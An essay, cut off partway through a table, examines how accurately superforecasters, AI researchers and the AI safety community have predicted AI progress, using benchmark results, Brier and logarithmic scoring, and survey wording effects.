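# Should AI safety researchers trust their own forecasts of AI progress?

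## What it means to trust a forecast of AI progress

AI forecasting is the attempt to predict what AI systems will be able to do, how soon, and with what effect on the rest of the world. Companies do it to plan their spending, and governments do it to plan their laws. People in the AI safety community work to prevent serious harm from AI, and some of them do so by evaluating models or forecasting AI progress. The community is small, with about 1,100 people working full time at AI safety organisations in 2025, up from roughly 400 three years earlier, though this count misses academics who do the same work under another name. Members choose projects, jobs, grants and policy demands partly based on their own predictions of how fast AI will improve. If those predictions are poor, much of their effort goes to the wrong place or comes at the wrong time.

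### What the safety community predicts

A capability forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. Many such forecasts concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score AI systems. For its 2025 survey, the AI Digest collected predictions from 421 people, and the research group Epoch AI later analyzed how accurate they were. Respondents predicted scores on five benchmarks, covering machine-learning research, programming, cybersecurity, computer use and advanced mathematics. They also predicted how dangerous OpenAI would rate its own models, how much OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would earn in total, and how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

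Once AI systems solve nearly every task in a benchmark, their scores stop being informative. So forecasters also track an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes these measurements. In December 2025 it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, so the model could be expected to succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person that long.

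The most consequential predictions are about dates. A "timeline" is a person's probability distribution over when some very advanced level of AI will arrive. People define "very advanced" differently. The best-known term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Surveys often ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the AI Digest's respondents expected HLMI by 2030. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, prefers a narrower milestone, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which is AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than the AI.

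Forecasters often use short-term measurements to estimate these dates. The AI Futures Project's original model, for instance, used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an AI would need to take over a company's programming. Effective compute is the computation used in training, multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has a large weakness, because it is unclear which time horizon, if any, would be long enough.

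People tend to quote a timeline as a single year, which leaves out how widely the forecast spreads its probability. The philosopher Toby Ord gives an example in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the AI Futures Project known for expecting advanced AI soon, published a probability distribution for when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Someone who took "2030" to mean within a year or two of that date would have misunderstood his forecast.

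### What rests on the predictions

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would focus on AGI and do little or no new research on careers in unrelated fields, partly because AGI seemed plausible by 2030. It described the move as "taking a bet" and suggested that readers ask whether their own actions fit their best-guess timelines. Early in 2026, it kept the strategy but changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade", because it had come to think AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030.

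Funders of AI safety work also face forecasting problems. The first question in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) is how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. Such a loss would matter for safety work if, as Chen suspects, many of its funders have their wealth tied up in AI. One commenter reported getting an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's model, but would have guessed higher.

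Individuals often need a forecast to judge whether a slow project will have an effect in time. Ord's examples include a PhD, a new research field and a career change. He once thought AGI was too close for him to write another book. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight, because he estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect and puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. Policy demands can depend even more directly on forecast dates. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecast of SAR to 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) and argued that, if they were right, a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier AI development was urgent.

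### How to score a forecast

Nobody can score a forecast until its question resolves, that is, until the answer is known. For yes/no questions there are two standard checks. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 70% to a hundred events and about seventy of them occur, the forecaster is calibrated at that level. The Brier score measures accuracy question by question. It takes the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and averages this over all the questions:

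Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has probability p but states q. The expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when q equals p, so overstating or understating their confidence makes the expected score worse.

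A made-up example shows why both checks are necessary. Ruth and Omar answer the same four questions about what AI systems will do by the end of next year. Ruth is cautious and answers 50% each time, while Omar gives more confident answers.

| Will an AI system, by the end of next year, ... | Outcome | Ruth | Squared error | Omar | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| score above 90% on a programming benchmark? | Yes | 50% | 0.25 | 90% | 0.01 |
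| reach a 50% time horizon of one week? | Yes | 50% | 0.25 | 90% | 0.01 |
| solve half of a new set of mathematics problems? | No | 50% | 0.25 | 90% | 0.81 |
| complete every task in a computer-use test? | No | 50% | 0.25 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Brier score (average) | | | 0.25 | | 0.21 |

Ruth is perfectly calibrated, since half of her 50% events happened, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which of the four to prepare for. Omar is overconfident, since he said 90% three times and was right twice. He still has the better (lower) Brier score because his forecasts separated likely events from unlikely ones. Starting from Ruth's 0.25, his poor calibration adds about 0.04 and his ability to tell the events apart subtracts about 0.08, which leaves him at 0.21.

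Four questions are very few, though. If the time-horizon question had resolved "no", Omar's score would have been 0.41 and Ruth's still 0.25, reversing their ranking. A forecaster's reputation based on a handful of successes can likewise depend on a single answer.

Neither measure shows whether a forecast was too slow or too fast. The signed error does, and it also gives the size of the miss. Omar's four probabilities add up to 2.8 expected successes, but only two occurred, so he leaned towards forecasting progress that was too fast. Ruth's add up to two, so she had no lean. Signed error is also the natural measure when the forecast is a quantity. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey predicted a top score of 62% on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and the actual score was 82%, so the forecast was 20 points too slow. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, the median forecast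 was 88% and the result was 80.9%, so the forecast was about seven points too fast. The two errors average to about six and a half points too slow, which describes neither of them. An average signed error can reveal a habitual lean, but it may hide large errors that cancel out.

Scores are also hard to compare across different sets of questions, because forecasters score better when the questions are easier or when they answer later. When the AI Digest survey opened, it gave 55% as the best existing result on SWE-bench Verified. Several weeks later, the organisers updated their reference figures to include OpenAI's o3 model, which had reached 71.7%. People who answered after the update had an easier task than those who answered before it.

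### Three senses of trust

Trusting a forecast may mean adopting its probability as one's own. Someone who trusts a forecast of 60% in this sense would bet at those odds.

Trusting a forecast may also mean only believing it more than the alternatives, which is a much weaker commitment, since a bad forecast can still be the best one available. The easiest alternative is trend extrapolation, which continues the past rate of change. Another is to ask superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on politics and economics. A third is to ask domain experts, usually AI researchers in this case, who are chosen for their knowledge of the subject regardless of their forecasting record. It is not obvious which group to prefer. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma,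 Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give forecasting skill relative to knowledge of AI in forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

Trust may also mean letting the forecast settle a decision, so that a different number would have led to a different choice. Whether the forecast can do this depends as much on the decision as on the forecast. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist can accept the same forecast and reach different conclusions, because they weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently.

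In another invented example, a student must choose between a five-year PhD and a job testing AI models that starts now. The prevailing forecast in the safety community is a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years. The student thinks this is too high and would say 35%. The only other forecast available, from a survey of AI researchers, implies 10%. The student therefore doesn't believe the community's number but trusts it more than the survey's, which is further from 35%.

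Whether the student's choice depends on which forecast they trust depends on the payoffs. Suppose the PhD is worth 10 units of impact if the student finishes before transformative AI arrives and 2 if not, while the job is worth 5 either way. If p is the probability that AI arrives first, the PhD has an expected value of 10 − 8p. That is 6.0 on the community's forecast of 50%, 7.2 on the student's own 35% and 9.2 on the survey's 10%. The PhD beats the job on all three, so the student can ignore the disagreement about timelines. But if the job is worth 7, it beats the PhD on the community's forecast and loses on the other two, so the choice depends on whether to believe the community's forecast.

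Conversely, a person can act on a number without believing it. Ord describes a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting within a year. The mayor might well suspect that the true figure is nearer 5%, but either figure is high enough to justify an evacuation plan.

### The argument for reliance

People in the safety community seldom spell out why they rely on its forecasts. A reasonable reconstruction has five premises:

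1. The community's forecasts on resolved questions were good, or at least better than the alternatives.
2. That accuracy carries over to the long-term questions that matter.
3. Membership and motive do not bias the forecasts beyond correction.
4. Agreement inside the community reflects several sources of evidence.
5. The decision depends on the forecast.

If all five hold, a member of the community who faces such a decision has good reason to rely on its forecasts.

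The "or" in premise 1 matters because a community can forecast better than everyone else and still miss badly. Such a community has earned comparative trust, but it hasn't given anyone a reason to adopt its numbers as they stand.

Premise 2 is necessary because AGI is a single event and no forecast of it has been resolved yet, so all the scores come from nearer and narrower questions. Sarma and colleagues warn that a forecaster may be well calibrated on whether a system will pass 90% on a named benchmark by a named year, but poorly calibrated on when AI will reach human-level general intelligence.

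Premise 3 covers two sorts of distortion. A selection effect arises when the people or forecasts one sees are not representative of the whole. For example, people who expect advanced AI soon have more reason than others to join the safety community and then to answer its surveys. Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence in favor of a conclusion one has reason to want. A biased forecast can still be useful, but only if readers know roughly how large the bias is and it stays fairly steady from year to year. For instance, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, and that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

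Premise 4 concerns how much evidence agreement among forecasters provides. A hundred people who agree after separate investigations provide far more evidence than a hundred who read the same model and adopted its median. Deference means adopting another person's forecast out of trust in them, without judging the evidence oneself. It is often sensible for the individual, but it makes a consensus look better supported than it is.

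Premise 5 is about the choice itself, and it can be false even when every forecast is excellent. It was false for the student, because the PhD was the better option at all three probabilities.

The sections that follow test each premise in turn, beginning with the record of the forecasters whom the safety community would have to beat.

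## How accurately superforecasters and surveyed AI researchers have predicted AI progress

Superforecasters and AI researchers have made many predictions about AI that can now be checked. Most of those about capabilities put progress too late, in one case apparently by almost three decades. These errors don't all reflect equally badly on the forecasters, because several came from a single surprise and others depended on how the organisers worded the question.

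### The first benchmark contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from people on Hypermind, a platform for paid forecasters. They predicted the best score on each of four AI benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. On one benchmark, a set of competition problems for school students called MATH, the best model at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, about what they had expected for 2025.

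They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects (57.1% forecast, 67.5% actual), and slightly underestimated it on a video-recognition benchmark. They overestimated progress on the fourth benchmark, which measured how well image classifiers resist deliberately misleading inputs (70.4% forecast, 66.6% actual). Their two large errors were both on language-model benchmarks.

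A year later Steinhardt compared several groups' forecasts of the June 2023 scores on MATH and MMLU. His own forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were the most accurate. AI experts came next, then superforecasters, then the Hypermind forecasters. Two questions are too few to establish a ranking, but the experts and superforecasters came from a much larger tournament, which has since produced more results.

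### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts to answer questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some questions concerned the next few years and others the rest of the century. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants worked through four stages of deliberation over four months. The organisers gave them incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

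By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of these concerned AI's performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
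|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In the first three rows, the outcome is a score that the forecasters did not know in advance, so even a good forecaster would not have given it a probability near 100%. If the figures are the probabilities they gave to a score at least as high as the real one, an unbiased forecaster would average about 50% over many such questions, because the real score would be above their median forecast half the time. By that standard, both groups were biased towards predicting slow progress, and the superforecasters were much more biased.

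The four misses share a cause, however, so they are not independent evidence. Language models improved faster after 2022 than almost anyone expected, which raised scores on all four tests.

#### How the scoring rule changes the gap

How far the experts were ahead on the Olympiad question depends on how one scores it. The usual alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which for a single question is:

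Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Lower scores are again better. Someone who says 50% scores 0.69 whatever happens, while someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite score. As with the Brier score, forecasters can expect the best score by stating the probability they believe.

| Scoring rule | Superforecasters (2.3%) | Domain experts (8.6%) | Gap |
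|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| Logarithmic | 3.77 | 2.45 | 1.32 |

The two groups did almost equally badly on the Brier score, with the experts' penalty only about an eighth lower. A Brier score can't exceed 1, so every forecast near zero scores close to that maximum if the event happens. The experts' penalty is about a third lower on the logarithmic score, where the gap depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. The experts gave the gold medal 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did, so the gap is the natural logarithm of 3.7, or about 1.3.

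The ratio between two probabilities can matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to prepare. If preparing costs 5% of the loss it would prevent, it is worthwhile when the probability of that loss is 8.6% but not when it is 2.3%. That difference in probability barely changes a Brier score.

But under either rule, one gold medal can't show which group better judges how often such surprises happen. Suppose the superforecasters kept giving 2.3%, and the other group 8.6%, to a long series of similar long shots. The superforecasters would lose slightly less each time nothing happened. They would have the better Brier score overall if fewer than about one in 18 of the events occurred, and the better logarithmic score if fewer than about one in 21 did.

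#### Results across all subjects

The tournament did include many unlikely events that failed to happen, and over all 38 questions the experts' advantage disappeared. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field had nearly identical accuracy. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes this as overall parity. (Accuracy also had almost no correlation with participants' beliefs about long-term risks.)

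Experts in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. These results don't show whether the AI experts understood something about language models that generalists missed, or whether people who work on a technology tend to expect it to advance quickly and, in AI, happened to be closer to the truth.

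Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters famous, had found something similar among specialists in politics and economics in the late twentieth century. According to *Long range subjective probability* (2016), specialists forecasting in their own field struggled to outperform people from other fields, and they had trouble beating base-rate extrapolation when predicting changes in leadership, policy and macroeconomic indicators.

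The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that moved slowly. AI benchmark scores can change quickly, so "no change" is not a good forecast for them. In Steinhardt's contest, it would have predicted 6.9% on MATH, but the actual score was 50.3%. Trend extrapolation is a more serious competitor to human forecasters, though anyone using it for AI still has to decide which past period to extrapolate from.

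The forecasters did show some skill. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. The Institute also took the median of the participants' answers, which improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual performance. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that they beat the trend.

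Taking the median forecast helps when people err in different directions. Suppose five people predict a benchmark score and answer 20%, 35%, 40%, 60% and 90%. If the result is 45%, the median is off by five points, while the average person is off by 20. If the result is 95%, everyone was too low, and the median is off by 55 points, which is worse than the average person's 46. Language models after 2022 were like the second case, because they surprised nearly everyone.

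The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%, a larger ratio than on the Olympiad question.

### Forecasts made after ChatGPT

Forecasters raised their predictions after they saw how fast language models were improving, but generally not by enough.

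In a 2025 study of biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists in biology and biosecurity when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most of the specialists expected this after 2030, but the Institute and SecureBio, a nonprofit that helped create the test, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level by April 2025. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI had this capability. Because o3 had it, the higher estimate already applied, years earlier than most of the specialists expected.

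The Institute's largest continuing project is a panel that has made forecasts about AI since June 2025. It includes more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and people who work on AI policy. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the organisers survey the groups monthly and record their beliefs as numbers.

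Several of their predictions have already met reality:

| Question | Group forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 | 14% (experts) | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
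| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI assistance at the end of 2025 | About 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |

Forecasts were furthest off on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In 2025, 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected AI to essentially master it by the end of 2030. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd, who joined the panel, predicted 32% for the end of 2026 and reports that most panelists predicted lower scores.

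The programming result is weak evidence of how badly experts misjudged AI's programming ability, because it comes from one benchmark with few problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a median expert forecast of 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, so OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seemed to have reached the 2030 level years early. A commenter on the post pointed out that the score was based on only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, four models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 solved five, or 33%, which is about three more than the 14% forecast implied. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be a much clearer miss, though still on a single small benchmark.

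Forecasts scored before their deadline will also be judged too slow more often than too fast, even if the forecasters have no bias either way. If someone predicts that AI will reach a time horizon of three hours by December and it does so in May, the forecast was clearly too slow. If they predict 20 hours, nobody can call the forecast too fast until December has passed. This affects Todd's October 2026 assessment, the broadest recent comparison, which finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress over the previous 18 months the most, and that AI experts did better but were still too slow. Early scoring probably exaggerates this pattern, but it can't explain results like FrontierMath, where AI had reached a level by September 2026 that most experts didn't expect even by 2030.

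The panel did not underestimate everything. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. Their large errors were about what AI can do and how much AI companies earn.

#### What the time-horizon forecasts assume

When the survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. That is close to the average rate METR had measured since 2019 and slower than the rate since 2024, so the experts were in effect expecting a return to the long-run trend.

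Their next answer, an even chance that AI would reach an eight-hour horizon by 2030, implied a much sharper slowdown. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about one and a quarter doublings, so if the horizon reached 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, each further doubling would take more than two years. Someone could defend that forecast by arguing that a shortage of computing power or data will soon slow progress. But the two medians may come from different people, and many respondents probably answered each question separately, without working out the growth rate their answers implied.

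The median superforecaster expected an eight-hour horizon by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had predicted slower AI progress than experts had. So superforecasters don't have a consistent bias relative to experts that one could correct for.

In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050. Half of 80% is 40%, so their overall chance of agreement by 2050 was roughly 40%. They also gave a 75% conditional chance by 2065, or about 60% overall, so their overall chance reaches 50% somewhere between those years. The superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a conditional median of 2047.

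This panel partly overlaps with the safety community. Its 119 policy experts include people from Epoch AI and from GovAI, an AI governance research centre, and Todd is also on the panel. But the experts' professional backgrounds seem to make little difference to their forecasts. When the Institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than the roughly 20 expected by chance.

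### Surveys of AI researchers

The AI Impacts surveys are the main source for what AI researchers as a profession expect. AI Impacts, a project led by Katja Grace, contacts people who have published at leading AI conferences and journals. Its surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The latest survey, described in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, took place in 2024. Unlike the tournament participants, the respondents have no record of forecasting skill. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

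In the best-known result, the researchers' combined forecast for when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI moved 13 years earlier in a single year, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which may be why researchers changed their minds.

The surveyed researchers' forecasts for specific tasks changed far less than their forecast for when AI could do every task, which moved 13 years earlier. Grace and colleagues asked about the same 32 tasks in 2022 and 2023. The 2023 respondents expected 21 of them sooner and 11 later than the 2022 respondents had, and the average date moved one year earlier. It is hard to see why the general forecast should change so much more than the task forecasts. A few very difficult tasks could determine the date for all of them, and researchers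 might have changed their minds mainly about those. But it seems more likely that many answered the general question from an overall impression of AI, which had changed a lot during 2023.

#### All tasks and all occupations

AI Impacts also asked some researchers when machines would achieve "full automation of labor", meaning they could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, and the two dates should be close together. In 2023 the researchers gave a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116, a gap of 69 years. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

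Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. They offer several possible explanations:

- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before answering about all occupations, respondents had to consider four specific jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then name one that might be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made complete automation seem further off.
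- Some people may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- Some may have answered when companies would actually replace their workers, although the question said "Think feasibility, not adoption".

The last misunderstanding appears in a review for RAND by Sarma and colleagues, who describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's instructions ruled out that reading. If professional analysts can read the question this way, many respondents probably did too.

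*AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentary on the results, argues that the contrast between the dates "makes no sense" and that the researchers were probably thinking more clearly about tasks than about occupations. That may be right, but it lets readers keep the date they find plausible and discard the other. *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* recommends quoting both questions and giving ranges instead of medians, which is safer.

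#### Asking for a year or a probability

In a more controlled comparison, AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of two versions of the same question. It asked half of them in how many years HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. It asked the other half how likely HLMI was to be feasible within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

| Version | Time until a 50% chance of HLMI | Date |
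|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 17 years | 2040 |
| Fixed years | 34 years | 2057 |

A perfectly consistent person would give the same distribution whichever wording they saw. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have held much the same beliefs, so the difference must come almost entirely from the wording. The difference is larger than the 13-year shift between surveys. One plausible cause is that respondents take the periods of 10, 20 and 50 years as a hint about what range of answers is reasonable. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight, which makes the 2047 date a compromise between them.

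The results also depend on the analysts' choices. They fit a curve called a gamma distribution to each person's three answers, then average everyone's curves. A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three points. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. For example, if three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 30% and 10%, their mean is 43% and their median is 30%. If the pattern is similar in other years, an analyst who uses the mean will report an earlier date for HLMI than one who uses the median.

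Wording effects of this size imply that many researchers have no settled view of when HLMI will arrive, and instead work out an answer when asked, influenced by details of the question. In the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median answers for full automation of labor were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. These round figures also suggest the lack of a settled view, since they look more like a way of saying "a long time" than the result of a calculation.

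Surveying more researchers wouldn't solve this, because a larger sample only gives a more precise average for a particular wording, and the wording can shift the answer by 17 years. Changes over time are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, provided the wording stays the same. AI Impacts used both versions of the question in 2022 and 2023. In 2023, even the version that produces later dates gave 34 years, less than the combined figure of 37 in 2022, so researchers did come to expect HLMI sooner.

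#### The forecast about mathematics

The wording problem is worst for vague and distant questions, so forecasts about concrete tasks would be a better test of the researchers. The 2023 survey covered 39 specific tasks, from folding laundry to installing the electrical wiring in a new house. Many of these forecasts are still hard to score, because AI Impacts counted a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. When no laboratory has tried, whether one could is a matter of opinion.

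Solving a famous mathematics problem is an exception, because success is public. The survey's example was the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. In 2023, researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem of this kind, the longest wait for any of the 39 tasks, and 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. When AI Impacts asked again in December 2024, the median forecast for solving a famous problem was about 2054.

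AI Impacts published those answers in September 2026. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow that same month. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. On that evidence, the researchers' median forecast, made less than two years earlier, was about 28 years too late.

The expert panel had done better. In 2025 its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium problem by 2040. The most optimistic quarter said at least 81%, and the most pessimistic quarter said 30% or less. Some of the difference between the panel and the survey must come from the wording, because helping a mathematician is easier than solving a problem alone.

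Todd chose the mathematics question because the miss was so striking, so it can't represent all 39 tasks. A median of 2054 also allows some chance of early success, and a single early success would not prove wrong someone who gave 2026 a 5% chance. But if researchers have any advantage in forecasting their own field, they should have had it on this question. Language models were already improving quickly at mathematics in December 2024, yet the typical researcher still expected to wait about 30 years.

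The survey's date for HLMI needs similar caution when people use it as a check on the safety community. The AI researchers gave HLMI an even chance by 2047, 17 years later than the 2030 date from the AI Digest's respondents. The 2047 date is an average across two versions of the survey question, which gave 2040 and 2057 and so also differ by 17 years. Wording alone can't explain the disagreement, since even the earlier of those dates is ten years after 2030. Still, a critic who cites 2047 as the profession's view and a supporter who cites the 13-year shift as proof that the profession is catching up are both relying on this average.

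## How accurately the safety community has predicted the next year or two

The safety community has published fewer forecasts that anyone can check, and most of them cover only 2025 and 2026. Its predictions of benchmark scores for 2025 were mostly close. It did much worse at predicting how much AI companies would earn and how much the public would worry about technology. In 2026, progress was faster than several forecasts that had looked bold in January.

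### Benchmark scores in 2025

The AI Digest survey is the largest collection of these forecasts. Its organisers recruited respondents mainly through X and a monthly newsletter and didn't specifically sample safety researchers, but the respondents held views common in the safety community. According to Epoch AI, three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. They were also fairly junior. About 73% had professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less.

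The last column of this table shows the improvement that the median respondent predicted as a percentage of the actual improvement. A figure below 100% means the median respondent underestimated progress.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Best score in 2025 | Share of the gain predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55%, or 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% | 127–177% |
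| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% | 96–98% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code the AI starts with and 1 matches a standard set by human experts. On the other four benchmarks, the median forecast missed by about 10 percentage points on average. A forecast of no change, even from o3's scores, would have missed by about 30. The respondents therefore foresaw most of a very large improvement, which the superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament had failed to do.

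The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks. OpenAI announced o3 soon after the survey opened, and about two-thirds of the people on the survey's leaderboard answered after the announcement. They had to predict a rise of 17 points, compared with 39 for earlier respondents. The recorded outcomes are also somewhat uncertain. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% on OSWorld and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error. The RE-Bench result came from a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and a stronger model might have scored higher.

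Few respondents explained their answers, but the explanations suggest why the Cybench forecasts were wrong. Some respondents based their forecasts on how hard the tasks looked and ignored the trend in the scores. Others expected companies to withhold high scores, because a model that does well on Cybench might also be good at cyberattacks. For SWE-bench Verified, respondents pointed out that companies were working hard to raise the score, and that scores tend to climb quickly once a benchmark is partly solved. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and finds it slightly puzzling that the score stopped near 81%.

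FrontierMath also allows a rough comparison with the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The AI Digest's respondents predicted 40% by the end of 2025. Most of the panel answered months later and predicted less than 32% by the end of 2026. The safety community's forecast was far closer, but one benchmark can't establish that it forecasts better than other experts.

### Risk levels, revenue and public concern

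The other questions concerned events outside the benchmarks. Four were about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which the company rated its own models as low, medium, high or critical in several areas of risk.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI's cybersecurity rating rise from low to medium? | 60% | Yes |
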